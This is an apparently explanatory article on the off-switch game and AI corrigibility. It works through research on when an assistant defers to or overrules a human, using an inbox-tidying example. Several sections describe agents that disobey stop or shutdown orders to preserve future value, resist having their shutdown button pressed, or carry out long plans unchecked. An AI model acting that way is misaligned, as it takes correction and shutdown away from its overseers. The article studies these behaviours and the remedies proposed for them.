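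Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept Armstrong and Mindermann's result and avoid it by collecting extra data. They train a model on behaviour for which the true reward is known, and it learns to infer reward directly from behaviour without an explicit theory of human error. The model scored close to the maximum on an existing test of learning from flawed behaviour. The method requires people to behave the same way in use as in training, so an assistant trained on calm users might misread one who types in capitals.

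When several people give input, an agent can estimate how reliable each one is by comparing them. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the values of items together with the reliability of each worker who compares them, on a scale where 1 is ideal, 0 is random and −1 is adversarial. The method stayed accurate in tests with many random and adversarial workers. But the data depend only on reliability multiplied by the difference in value, so Shejole and colleagues have to choose the scale. Reversing the sign of every value and every reliability would also fit the data equally well, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. Choosing between the two versions requires an assumption, such as that most workers mean well.

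*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets reliability vary with measured characteristics and fits it together with the rewards. The joint fit is harder than fitting rewards alone because the objective is not convex, so a search can stop at an answer that is only locally best. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that estimating reliability from human data is better than assuming a default value, even when people have systematic biases.

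*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts the reliability assigned to each judgement when training language models on human preferences, so that judgements likely to reflect a bias count for less. An off-switch agent could discount hasty commands in the same way, but it would need evidence of haste other than its own disagreement with them. The agent has already updated its joint belief on the command, so using the command again to lower the user's reliability would count the same evidence twice.

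## How does the calculation work when the reward must be learned from many decisions?

So far the assistant has had one proposal and one unknown number, U. A real assistant makes many decisions for the same person, and an order to leave her newsletters alone is also weak evidence about what she wants done with her receipts. To use that evidence, the assistant needs a reward function that assigns a value to every action based on the same unknowns.

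Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a long series of orders and may disobey any of them. Each action has a list of features x, such as how many messages it removes and how old they are. (The paper's symbol for the features is φ, which already stands for the height of the bell curve.) The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

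θᵀx = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

The human knows the weights θ. The robot has a Gaussian prior over them, so its belief about the value of any single action is Gaussian too.

In each round the human orders one of the available actions, and the robot then follows the order or does something else. The human is noisily rational, meaning that she orders an action with probability proportional to exp(θᵀx/β). With only two actions, one worth 0, this is the logistic formula used so far. The robot's choice has no effect on which actions come up next, so it never has to give up reward to gain information.

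### Orders about related jobs

Suppose the inbox assistant has several jobs, such as archiving newsletters and filing receipts. Each job's value is the sum of a shared part (how much the user likes a tidy inbox) and a part specific to that job. The assistant expects each part to be worth half an hour, with a variance of one half, and treats the parts as independent. Every job then has μ = σ = 1, as before, and the values of any two jobs have a correlation of 0.5. Let β be 1 again.

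One order to leave the newsletters alone lowers the estimate for that job from 1 hour to 0.413 hours. Her order depends only on the value of the newsletter job, so the estimate for receipts falls by the correlation times that drop, 0.5 × 0.587, to 0.706 hours.

The evidence adds up across jobs. If she stops each of K jobs once, the exponential factors in her answers move the centre of the prior for every job from μ to

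μ − (1 + (K − 1)ρ)σ²/(2β),

where ρ is the correlation. The term with K − 1 comes from the other jobs. Because the jobs are interchangeable, the estimates still have the same sign as this centre. With ρ = 0.5, one override for each of three jobs brings all three estimates to exactly zero, and one for each of four jobs makes all four negative. An assistant that considered each job in isolation would carry out all four, since a single override leaves an estimate of 0.413.

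### When disobedience pays

Milli and colleagues define *obedience* as the probability that the robot does what the human has just ordered. The *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward the robot expects to earn compared with following the order. They write it as Δ, but it is not the incentive to defer. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a positive advantage requires some disobedience.

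The best possible robot updates its belief about θ on every order, including the current one, and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Since the reward is linear in θ, an action's expected reward is the posterior mean of θ multiplied by the action's features, so the robot needs only that mean from its belief to choose. By Theorem 1 of the paper, this robot's advantage is not negative in any round. The reasoning resembles that of Good's theorem, because the robot hears the order without giving up any reward and can always follow it.

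By Theorem 3, the best robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she is, her order rules out every θ for which another action would have been better. The ordered action is best for every remaining θ, so it is also best on average. If she sometimes errs, the robot eventually knows θ well enough to recognise an error, and obeying would then lose reward.

Theorem 2 applies to any robot that acts on an estimate of θ that converges to the true value. The robot's advantage approaches its maximum, the gap between the reward from perfect orders and the reward from the human's actual orders. The robot's obedience approaches the share of the human's orders that are optimal. A robot therefore gains more in the long run from overruling a less reliable human, but it learns more slowly from her because her orders are noisier evidence.

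Each round of the simulations had ten actions, each with ten features. The features and θ came from standard Gaussian distributions, and β was 2. As the robot learned, it obeyed less often, until it followed only the optimal orders, while its advantage rose to the maximum. For a θ of typical length, a human with β = 2 picks the best of the ten actions roughly half the time, so the robot ends up overruling about half of her orders.

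### A robot that ignores its prior

The robot in those simulations ignored the prior and used the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the θ that makes the human's orders so far most probable, instead of Bayes' rule. Milli and colleagues considered this estimate as a substitute for full Bayesian updating, which can require a great deal of computation in complex settings, and found that it also had other advantages.

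The maximum-likelihood robot gives the human the benefit of the doubt at the start. After a single order, scaling up any θ that favours the ordered action makes the order more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum unless the designers limit the length of θ. With a large limit, the robot follows the first order whenever at least one θ would make that order the best choice. It therefore follows the first order if any other robot that acts on an estimate of θ would. A Bayesian robot may refuse, as the inbox assistant does when its estimate after one "stop" is still 0.413.

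The maximum-likelihood robot is also unaffected by a wrong β. The likelihood depends only on θ/β, so a robot that believes β is four times its true value estimates a θ four times as long as it would with the correct β. This multiplies the estimated reward of every action by four, so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

After n overrides and k permissions, the inbox assistant's maximum-likelihood estimate of U is β ln(k/n), which is negative exactly when overrides outnumber permissions, whatever β is. But the Bayesian assistant stops only when overrides exceed permissions by more than 2βμ/σ². With μ = σ = 1, if it believes β is 4 when it is really 1, its threshold rises from 2 to 8. The mistake affects the threshold because the prior value of tidying is expressed in hours, and β determines how many overrides outweigh a given number of hours.

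This robustness applies only to the ranking of actions, so a robot with the wrong β would still misjudge whether a job is worth a known sacrifice, such as ten minutes of the user's time. The proof also assumes that the human is noisily rational with some β, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not.

### Features the robot does not know about

A wrong list of features can do more damage. Suppose the user wants to keep all mail from her family, but the assistant's features describe only the age and size of messages. The assistant then cannot represent her preference, and it will treat her orders to protect old family mail as mistakes.

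Milli and colleagues varied the number of features available to the maximum-likelihood robot. Irrelevant extra features made it more obedient than it would have been with the correct list, but its advantage still reached the maximum. When features were missing, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could be negative, meaning that the human would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. They conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

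They also propose a trial period in which the robot can discover that features are missing. It obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it also works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the only one it had heard. A maximum-likelihood robot should nearly always follow such an order. If it would have refused more than a small fraction of the ten, no θ in its model can explain those orders, so it concludes that its model is wrong and obeys permanently. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when none were.

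The test works because, with too few features, some actions can never be optimal. With one feature, only the actions with its largest and smallest values can be optimal, so eight of the ten possible orders would reveal the problem. With nine features, however, ten randomly placed actions are all corners of the shape they span, so each is optimal for some θ. In the paper's own setting, the test would therefore fail to detect that one feature is missing.

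The test would also fail for an off switch. If the only orders are "stop" and "go on", some θ can explain either order for any action with a nonzero feature. A robot that checks its orders one at a time would therefore pass the test however poor its list of features was. It would have to look for contradictions between orders instead, such as a user who protects one old message and deletes another with identical features.

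### A belief about a whole function

A weighted sum also cannot represent a user who likes a moderate amount of tidying unless the designers add a suitable feature. Benavoli and colleagues avoid the need for a fixed list by using a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over entire functions. As Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, explain, the values of any finite set of options have a joint Gaussian distribution under such a belief. A mean function gives the expected value of each option, and a *kernel* gives the covariance between any two. A common kernel is

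σ² exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)),

where d is the distance between the options. The length scale ℓ determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance.

The running example is a woman's preferred temperature at home. Her utility has three peaks, one each for exercise, work and relaxation. A model with a length scale of 1.5 degrees learns from her answers to questions such as whether she prefers 19 degrees to 15. After 19 comparisons, none of which included 18 degrees, the model cannot predict whether she prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40, it predicts with near certainty that she prefers 20, although she still has not been asked to compare the two. It infers this from her answers about nearby temperatures. Under the model's kernel, the utilities of temperatures two degrees apart have a correlation of 0.41, and those of temperatures five degrees apart have almost none.

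Doubling the number of observations makes the standard calculation take eight times as long, but some approximations scale much better.

### One override from a human with Gaussian noise

As before, the human in Benavoli and colleagues' model compares two noisy impressions, one of each option. If each impression has independent Gaussian noise, the difference between them has noise with twice the variance. Call the standard deviation of that difference τ. When the alternative is worth exactly 0, she allows an action of value U with probability Φ(U/τ), where Φ is again the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. (The paper's first version leaves out the doubling. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, correct it.)

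For this human, the agent's estimate after one override has an exact formula. Write U = μ + σz, where z is a standard Gaussian variable, and let s² = σ² + τ². The derivation needs two of the integrals that Benavoli and colleagues list in an appendix:

∫Φ(a + bz)φ(z)dz = Φ(a/√(1 + b²)),

∫zΦ(a + bz)φ(z)dz = (b/√(1 + b²)) × φ(a/√(1 + b²)).

The chance of an override at a given U is Φ(−U/τ), so a = −μ/τ and b = −σ/τ. With these values, the first integral gives the overall probability of an override, Φ(−μ/s). Multiplying the second by σ gives the average of (U − μ)Φ(−U/τ), which is −(σ²/s)φ(μ/s). By Bayes' rule, the override shifts the estimate of U by this average divided by the probability of an override:

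m(1) = μ − (σ²/s) × φ(μ/s)/Φ(−μ/s).

With μ = σ = τ = 1, s is √2 and the probability of an override is 0.240. The estimate is 1 − 0.707 × 0.311/0.240, or about 0.084 hours, which is five minutes. This is barely above zero, so the assistant would still tidy. Its incentive to defer is −0.240 × 0.084 = −0.020, so asking her first would lose her slightly more than a minute on average. The assistant starts to defer once σ exceeds about 1.07.

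The formula also covers the extreme cases from earlier. If τ is 0, s equals σ and the formula gives the estimate for a perfectly rational human, −0.525. As τ grows without limit, the estimate approaches μ.

This user is more reliable than the one with β = 1, whose override left an estimate of 0.413. The two respond alike near U = 0 if τ is about 1.6, and the formula then gives 0.382. The estimates differ more after a long run of overrides, because the chance that a human with Gaussian noise says "go on" falls faster than exponentially as the loss grows. After n overrides, the soft ceiling on U is near −τ√(2 ln n), whereas it is near −β ln n for the noisily rational user. With τ = 1.6, the assistant's estimate is about −3.1 hours after 100 overrides and −4.5 after 1,000, compared with −3.2 and −5.2 for the noisily rational user.

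A Gaussian process can extend the effect of an override to similar actions. Suppose the assistant proposes to archive all mail more than 12 months old, after considering other cut-offs. Each cut-off has μ = σ = 1, the length scale is three months, and τ is 1. She says "stop" once.

| Cut-off, in months | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the 12-month cut-off | 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
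| Estimate after the override, in hours | 0.084 | 0.444 | 0.876 | 0.990 |

The assistant now estimates that archiving everything older than three months is much better than the proposal she rejected, even though it would remove more of her mail. This kernel doesn't include the assumption that a person who objects to a mild measure will probably object to a drastic one. If the designers want the assistant to draw that conclusion, they have to build it into the prior.

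### The payoffs after learning from comparisons

Before deciding whether to defer, the agent in Benavoli and colleagues' game updates its Gaussian process on a set of the human's comparisons. Each answer makes values on one side less likely, so the updated belief is asymmetric. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) proves that the exact belief is a *skew* Gaussian process, an asymmetric variant of the ordinary kind. Its formula contains a Gaussian integral with as many dimensions as there are answers, so a long record has no formula as simple as the one above for a single override. Benavoli and colleagues therefore approximate the exact belief with an ordinary Gaussian process.

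The payoffs in their Lemma 4.1 depend on five quantities, most of which the agent reads off this approximate belief. Let μ₁ be its estimate for the proposed action and μ₀ its estimate for the status quo, and let D = μ₁ − μ₀. Let q² be the variance of its belief about the difference between the two values, and s² = q² + τ². Acting at once is worth μ₁, doing nothing is worth μ₀, and deferring is worth

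μ₁Φ(D/s) + μ₀Φ(−D/s) + (q²/s)φ(D/s).

The first two terms are the estimates for the two options, each weighted by the chance that she picks that option. The last term is what the agent gains because she tends to pick the better one. If the status quo is worth exactly 0, the formula reduces to the one given earlier for a single U.

The variance q² is the sum of the variances of the two values minus twice their covariance. Suppose the assistant's estimates are 1 hour for its proposal and 0 for the status quo, each with a standard deviation of 1, and τ is 1. If the two values are independent, q² is 2 and deferring beats acting by 0.108 hours. If their correlation is 0.9, q² is 0.2 and acting beats deferring by 0.133 hours. The assistant is equally unsure of each value in both cases, but in the second, most of its uncertainty is about things that would make both options better or both worse,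 and her choice between them cannot help with that.

The conclusions about when to defer match those Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached for a single U. But the agent's uncertainty now depends on data, so it shrinks as the human answers more questions. Unless the options are nearly equal in value, an agent whose human gives noisy answers eventually learns enough to stop asking. Obedience fell in a similar way in the simulations by Milli and colleagues.

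Benavoli and colleagues then add a penalty for each message, proportional to its length. The penalty for the comparisons the human has already sent is the same whatever the agent does next, so only the penalty for the extra reply affects its decision.

The size of this cost is hard to define because comparisons alone give utility no natural unit. Benavoli and colleagues set it as a fraction of the absolute value of the status quo, but that value depends on where one puts zero. In the original off-switch game, shutting down is worth 0, so by this definition messages would have a cost of 0. For the inbox assistant, stating the cost in minutes is simpler.

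### Choosing what to propose

An agent that has learned a whole reward function can also choose which action to propose. In a later paper, Benavoli and colleagues compare three rules for this choice. The *natural* rule proposes the action that would have the highest expected value if the human then chose perfectly. The *collaborative* rule maximises the value of deferring, allowing for her mistakes. The *corporate* rule maximises the chance that she accepts the proposal.

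Suppose τ = 1 and the assistant has two possible jobs, each with an estimated value of half an hour. It is nearly certain of the routine job's value (σ = 0.1) and very unsure of the ambitious job's value (σ = 2).

| Job | Chance that she approves | Value of deferring, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Ambitious | 0.59 | 0.99 |

The corporate rule picks the routine job, and the other two rules pick the ambitious one. The ambitious job might be very good or very bad, and the user can usually tell which. Even if the user is rational and the agent knows her utility exactly, the corporate rule allows any improvement, however small, because she would approve all of them. Benavoli and colleagues chose the name because the rule leads to many messages, and companies that charge by use earn more when people use their systems often.

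### When she cannot compare the options

The later paper also argues that some apparent noise comes from how developers collect data. To train a language model on human preferences, developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better, and many surveys do not allow the response "I can't compare these". A person with more than one goal may then answer inconsistently without making a mistake.

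Suppose the inbox user cares about saving time and about being able to find old messages. On a common scale, tidying is worth +2 for time and −1.5 for finding things. Each time she has to choose, she gives time a weight that averages one half but varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rest of the weight goes to finding things. Tidying has positive value when the weight on time exceeds 3/7, so she allows it about 76% of the time and stops it about 24%. If tidying were worth +0.25 on both counts, its average value would still be +0.25, but she would always allow it.

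Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person looks to the agent like someone whose choices contain Gaussian noise, with the amount depending on how far her goals conflict. An agent certain of the average value would therefore treat her choices as noisy and bypass her. If she can answer that two options are incomparable, and the agent learns a separate utility for each goal, then once again no alternative is better on every goal than deferring to her. If the agent instead used one constant τ for every question, it would trust her too much about trade-offs and too little about everything else.

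### What a single number leaves out

A reward model typically gives each answer a single score, so q is 0 in the formula for deferring. The last term disappears, leaving a weighted average of μ₁ and μ₀, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. This is why agents with only a best estimate never deferred in the 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues.

An agent with such a model is certain of its estimates, so it learns nothing from an override. The model also has no covariances, so an order about newsletters cannot change its estimate for receipts until someone retrains it.

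Benavoli and colleagues warn against ordinary neural networks only because these networks don't represent uncertainty. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that a Gaussian process is itself equivalent to a network with one layer and infinitely many hidden units.

The maximum-likelihood robot of Milli and colleagues keeps only one value of θ, yet it obeys early orders more readily than a Bayesian robot. It can do so because it fits θ again after every order, and because the human in that model gives an order in each round whether or not the robot asks. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot decides whether to ask. A robot with a single estimate would act at once if the estimate were positive, and it would hear the human's objection only if she happened to notice in time.

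## Does it pay to shut down when the agent could act again later?

So far, an agent that shut down gave up only the action it was considering. A real assistant would also give up everything it might have done afterwards, so it has to compare shutting down with the value of staying on, V. This is the total the agent expects to earn over all the remaining rounds if it follows its best plan. U is still the value of a single action.

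An override can be evidence that U is negative even while V stays positive. If doing nothing has zero value, V cannot be negative, because the agent can stay on and do nothing in every round, which has the same value as being off. In that case, an agent that only maximises expected value never strictly prefers to shut down, though it may be indifferent.

### A hundred rounds and two actions

Freedman and Gleave (2022) studied an off-switch game with many rounds in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the wider family of games in which a person and an agent share a goal that only the person knows. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In each round of their game, the agent can act, propose an action, do nothing or shut itself off for good. The person can tell it to shut down, but the agent decides whether to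 comply.

In their example, the game lasts 100 rounds and there are two actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth +1. The agent proposes the first, and a rational human tells it to shut down. The agent correctly concludes that the action is not worth taking. In a one-round game it would shut down, but here 99 rounds remain and it knows nothing about the second action. So it disobeys, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the second action in the next one. The human approves, and the agent earns her 99 over the remaining rounds.

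The agent could not know beforehand that the second action was good. Suppose its belief about an untried action is a standard Gaussian (μ = 0, σ = 1), so harm and benefit are equally likely. It proposes the action once and, if the user approves, repeats it in all 99 rounds. Each round is then worth E[max(U, 0)] = 0.399 on average, so V is 99 × 0.399, or about 39.5, while shutting down is worth 0. If the units are hours, as for the inbox assistant, the agent expects to save the user about a working week by ignoring her instead of shutting down.

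The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | V over 99 rounds |
|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian belief, rational human | 39.5 |
| The agent expects the untried action to lose an hour (μ = −1) | 8.2 |
| The human is noisily rational (β = 1) | 20.5 |
| The untried action has a correlation of 0.5 with the one she stopped | 19.7 |
| The agent has an endless supply of independent untried actions | 78.2 |

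Even if the agent expects the untried action to be bad, V is not negative, because the agent will take that action only if the human approves. V is lower if the two actions are related, because the human's first shutdown order is then evidence about both. If the agent's beliefs about both actions were initially standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, the average of max(U, 0) for the second action falls from 0.399 to 0.399 × (1 − ρ). It reaches zero only if the two values are perfectly correlated.

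### When the order itself is a warning

Elliott Thornley proved a related theorem about agents that can influence their own shutdown button. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen with the button unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request is a credible sign that continuing might be disastrous, and an agent that updates on it may come to prefer shutting down.

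Whether this works depends on what the request is evidence about. In the 100-round game, the request is evidence only about the action the agent has just proposed, so it doesn't change the expected value of the agent's other options. But suppose the agent might have a fault that would waste 10,000 hours of its user's time if it stayed on. Doing nothing would then be less safe than being off, and if a request raised the probability of such a fault above about 0.4%, the expected loss would exceed the 39.5 hours of future benefit. Thorstad is concerned with existential catastrophes, where the stakes are far larger, so a much smaller probability would be enough.

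### Adding a "wait" command

Freedman and Gleave's remedy is to let the human give a third answer, "wait," which means that the agent should not take the proposed action but may stay on and propose something else. A rational human says "wait" if the proposal is bad but another available action is good, and "shut down" only if no available action is worth taking.

Suppose there are two actions, the agent has an independent standard Gaussian belief about each, and she rejects the first. The two possible messages now have very different consequences:

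- "Wait" means that the second action is good. Its estimate rises to 0.798, and V is 99 × 0.798, or 79. The agent no longer needs to ask about it.
- "Shut down" means that the second action is bad too. Its estimate falls to −0.798, and V is 0.

Before she answers, the two messages are equally likely, so V averages 39.5, as it did without the new command. Adding "wait" helps because "shut down" now covers every action the agent might take. With three actions, "wait" is less specific, because it means only that at least one of the other two is good. Each then has a two-thirds chance of being good, so the agent still has a reason to ask.

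Lazarski and Fisac identify a broader class of games in which the human's first move can reveal her goal. The agent can then solve the rest of the game as if it had known the goal all along, instead of planning over all its possible future beliefs. Such planning is usually needed to find the best plan for a long game, but it soon becomes intractable.

However, "wait" makes the agent only indifferent between shutting down and staying on, and a small chance of error is enough to make staying on better. Suppose the agent knows that the first action is harmful, and that each of the human's messages has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. After she says "shut down", there is a 1% chance that the second action is good. If the agent asks about that action and she approves, the chance rises to 50%. A second approval raises it to 99%, with 98 rounds left to use the action. Staying on and asking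 up to twice is therefore worth about 0.76 hours, or 46 minutes. The agent would shut down only if each question took more than about 45 minutes of her time.

### Removing the future from the decision

A different approach is to design an agent that ignores V. Thornley and his colleagues train agents to have no preference between futures of different lengths. In one of their grid worlds, as Thorstad describes it, an agent collects coins for two steps, or for five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button whenever this lets it collect more coins. Their agent aims for each length equally often, however many coins the extra steps bring.

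Thorstad calls the lost coins a safety tax and points out that it has no upper limit. The trainers' measure of usefulness leaves out this loss because it compares an agent only with the best one that runs for the same length of time. In the example above, an agent equally likely to end the game or play 99 more rounds would lose half of the 39.5 hours on average.

Nayebi extends his ranked goals to a game with many rounds, where "off" leads to a permanent shutdown state. To count as corrigible, the agent must shut down in any round where either side chooses "off", and any agents it creates must do the same. The value of future work counts toward the task goal, which ranks below deference, so it cannot outweigh an order to stop as long as the gaps between the goals' weights are large enough to cover all the remaining rounds. This obedience doesn't depend on uncertainty about the reward, so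 it doesn't disappear as the agent learns, unlike the obedience of the robots that Milli and colleagues simulated.

### Plans that are too long to judge

Freedman and Gleave also relax the assumption that the human is rational. They treat a game with many rounds as a one-round game in which the agent proposes a whole plan, including what it will do after each possible answer. A four-round plan might be to ask in rounds one and three, shut down if the human says so, and otherwise keep acting until round four. They argue that people will make more mistakes as plans get longer, giving the agent more reason to overrule them.

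This could happen quickly with the inbox assistant. With μ = σ = 1, it defers only if fewer than about 7% of its user's answers are wrong. Suppose she misreads each step of a plan 2% of the time, and any misreading leads to a wrong answer. She would be wrong about 5.9% of three-step plans and 7.8% of four-step plans. If the assistant had the same belief about the value of both plans, it would ask her about the shorter one and carry out the longer one without asking.

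Their workaround is for the human to approve only plans that require the agent to ask her again before every small action. She can check for this requirement without working out everything else the agent might do under the plan, and each later question should be easy to answer.

One commenter on the post doubted that small actions are safer to judge, because a person who had to approve each bit a computer sends over the internet would have no idea what the bits would do together. One of the post's authors agreed that choosing the right scale for an action is an unsolved problem, since "make paperclips" could be a single action, but so could bending one piece of wire or running a whole factory. The commenter also thought that human error matters less than whether the agent understands it, since an agent that knows exactly how a person errs can allow for those errors.

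### The cost of asking

Asking about every small action also takes up the human's time. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the robot becomes nearly useless. The best plan will usually include some actions that the agent takes without asking.

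A question is worth more if its answer can be reused. For the inbox assistant with a perfectly rational user, asking about a single job is worth 0.083 hours, or five minutes. If it has 100 unrelated jobs, it should ask about each one only if answering takes her less than five minutes. A single question about a job it will repeat 100 times is worth 8.3 hours.

Repetition can even give the assistant a reason to consult a noisy user. With β = 1, it takes three overrides in a row to change the assistant's mind, which has a 6.3% chance of happening. The assistant would then avoid an expected loss of 0.302 hours each time it did the job. Asking up to three times is therefore worth about a minute if the assistant does the job once, and 1.9 hours if it does the job 100 times. The assistant stops asking as soon as the user gives permission, so it asks 1.4 questions on average. This assumes that each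 answer is a fresh judgement and that the assistant keeps the final decision.

Several recent proposals for language-model assistants use the same comparison. *Value of Information* (2026) has the model estimate how much an answer would improve the result and subtract the burden on the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has the assistant ask only if its best question, minus a penalty for asking, is worth more than its best immediate action. In its tests, messages within a word budget carry no penalty, and the penalty then rises steadily to 1 at twice the budget.

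An agent may also be able to find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that is missing something it needs for a task and can either search for it or ask a person. In one example, the agent asks at once if the fee for submitting a question is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the fee is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Once it has asked, the fee no longer affects its decisions, and while the person is unavailable, it keeps searching until five searches have failed.

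### Degrees of compliance

An agent that acts without asking may still stop when someone tells it to. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. The disobedient agents in their examples mostly pause or fall back on cautious behaviour, and are unlikely to carry out the action that prompted the order, so the human probably avoids the immediate harm even if she doesn't get the shutdown she asked for.

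In the comments, Gleave added that strict corrigibility may be neither attainable nor desirable, since nobody wants an assistant that asks about everything. He preferred an agent that asks when it is unsure, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated.

The commenter who raised the example of the bits accepted that there is a spectrum but doubted that slightly modified CIRL agents belong near the safe end. CIRL lets people correct an agent's beliefs about its goal but not how it forms them. The commenter also expected it to be very hard to use deep learning to build an AI that follows such a formal model. An author replied that the claim was about certain behaviours, such as pausing, not about CIRL agents in general. Another participant saw no advantage for CIRL over ordinary reward learning here, because the best policy under either would tend to avoid shutdown.

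The case for graceful failure is strongest when the human is rational, because a single order from her rules out the action she rejected. With a noisy user, the inbox assistant's estimate of the action's value is still 0.413 hours after one override, so it would continue the action she told it to stop. Pausing is also a poor substitute for shutdown if she wants the agent off for a reason unrelated to its latest proposal.

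### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) starts with an already trained agent and leaves it unchanged. In every round, the agent also chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. She can replace the action or shut the agent down only if it asks and she has chosen to oversee.

Their first theorem says that if the agent benefits from acting instead of asking, the human cannot be worse off. It has two assumptions:

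1. The game is a *Markov potential game*. When either player changes policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as a single score that both share.
2. The rest of the human's value, outside the shared score, does not fall when the agent asks less often.

If the agent gains by acting without asking, the first assumption implies that the shared score rises, and the second implies that the human's value rises at least as much. The simplest game that meets both assumptions gives the two players identical rewards, so the theorem is true by definition in that game.

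A less trivial version in the paper's appendix brings back the problem of future options. The human's only possible correction is permanent shutdown, and she chooses it with probability q if the agent asks. By not asking, the agent therefore gains q times the value of acting and staying on. If that value is 39.5 and q is 10%, the gain is almost 4, so the agent does not ask. The human benefits too, but only because Overman and Bayati assume that she values the agent's continued operation at least as much as the agent does. This assumption excludes an agent that wants to stay on more than she wants it to, which is the case where she would most need the off switch.

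The guarantee also weakens if the players' rewards differ slightly. Suppose each player's reward can differ from a common reward by up to κ per round, and that a reward one round later counts γ times as much. A change that benefits the agent can then reduce the human's total reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a difference of 0.01 per round allows a loss of up to 4.

In their experiments, Overman and Bayati gave both players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Deference comes from learning this reward structure, and they say the method does not rely on uncertainty about human preferences. They prove that if completely safe policies exist, one of them requires the least oversight, and neither player can reduce the asking and overseeing penalties alone without giving up safety.

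They also prove that if each correction lowers performance on the original task by at most ε, oversight lowers it by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total. When the correction is a shutdown, this bound holds only if being off is nearly as good as continuing, which is not true for an agent with 39.5 hours of useful work left.

In the first experiment, an agent had learned an efficient route across a grid before lava appeared on it in three places. The simulated human could recognise danger but did not know the way, so she corrected the agent with random safe moves. Touching lava carried a penalty of 50, while asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1. Ignoring later rounds, asking and overseeing were worthwhile together if they avoided a risk of lava above 0.4%. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the agent and human reduced their use of oversight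 from about half of all steps to 28%.

The second experiment used 144 simulated office and household tasks with unclear instructions, such as a request to place a first trade that did not specify the amount. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model learned to play the agent and the human. On tasks held out from training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. This shows that two models can learn to coordinate when the reward identifies the risky steps. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

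### When a shutdown lasts only one round

In Tong's warehouse game, "off" cancels one grab, and the robot can propose another in the next round. The robot therefore loses no future options by shutting down, and the command works much like Freedman and Gleave's "wait". Each side has private information, as in Garber and colleagues' one-round game.

The operator estimated a 30% chance of a hazard, which was too low for her to stop the robot. She would intervene above 430/1,270, or about 34%. Over several rounds, her estimate can cross this threshold in two ways.

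She may learn from accidents. On an unsafe shelf, a grab topples the stack or drops the item 90% of the time, which never happens on a safe one. She would discover the hazard after 1.1 grabs on average, with an expected loss of about 930. Tong proves that if the results were less clear, she would need at least L/η rounds on average, where L is the distance between her belief and the threshold in log odds, and η is the average amount of evidence per round. L is 0.18 here, so with η = 0.05 she would need at least 3.6 rounds on average.

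The robot can also warn her by asking only when there is a hazard. Tong assumes that she takes the request into account only from the next round, so the first dangerous grab still goes ahead. Let b be the robot's probability that a collapse would harm her. Suppose each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If b exceeds about 13%, warning her is then better than always acting. With b at 50%, the total gain is 2,780. Tong does not determine whether warning her is better than letting her learn from accidents, and the best policy over many rounds remains unknown.

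The robot is uncertain about the operator's reward, but its deference does not depend on that uncertainty. Even if b were 100%, it would still ask, because this interface gives it no way to cancel a dangerous grab by itself. If it could shut itself down, it would do so and spare her the question. Freedman and Gleave's agent, by contrast, asks only because it is uncertain about the value of its actions.

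## What if the agent's uncertainty runs out or is mistaken?

In the off-switch game, an agent has a reason to defer to the human only while it is unsure what the human wants. The inbox assistant keeps tidying until overrides outnumber permissions by more than 2βμ/σ², and this threshold grows without bound as its uncertainty σ shrinks. With μ = β = 1, the threshold is 2 when σ is 1 hour, 200 when σ is 0.1 hours and 20,000 when σ is 0.01 hours.

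A real assistant's σ would shrink as it learned. Suppose the assistant starts with μ = σ = 1 and then measures how much time tidying saves, with an independent Gaussian error of one hour each time. After N measurements that average 1 hour, its variance is 1/(1 + N) and the threshold is 2(1 + N), so each measurement offsets two orders to stop. After 99 measurements, σ is 0.1 and the threshold is 200.

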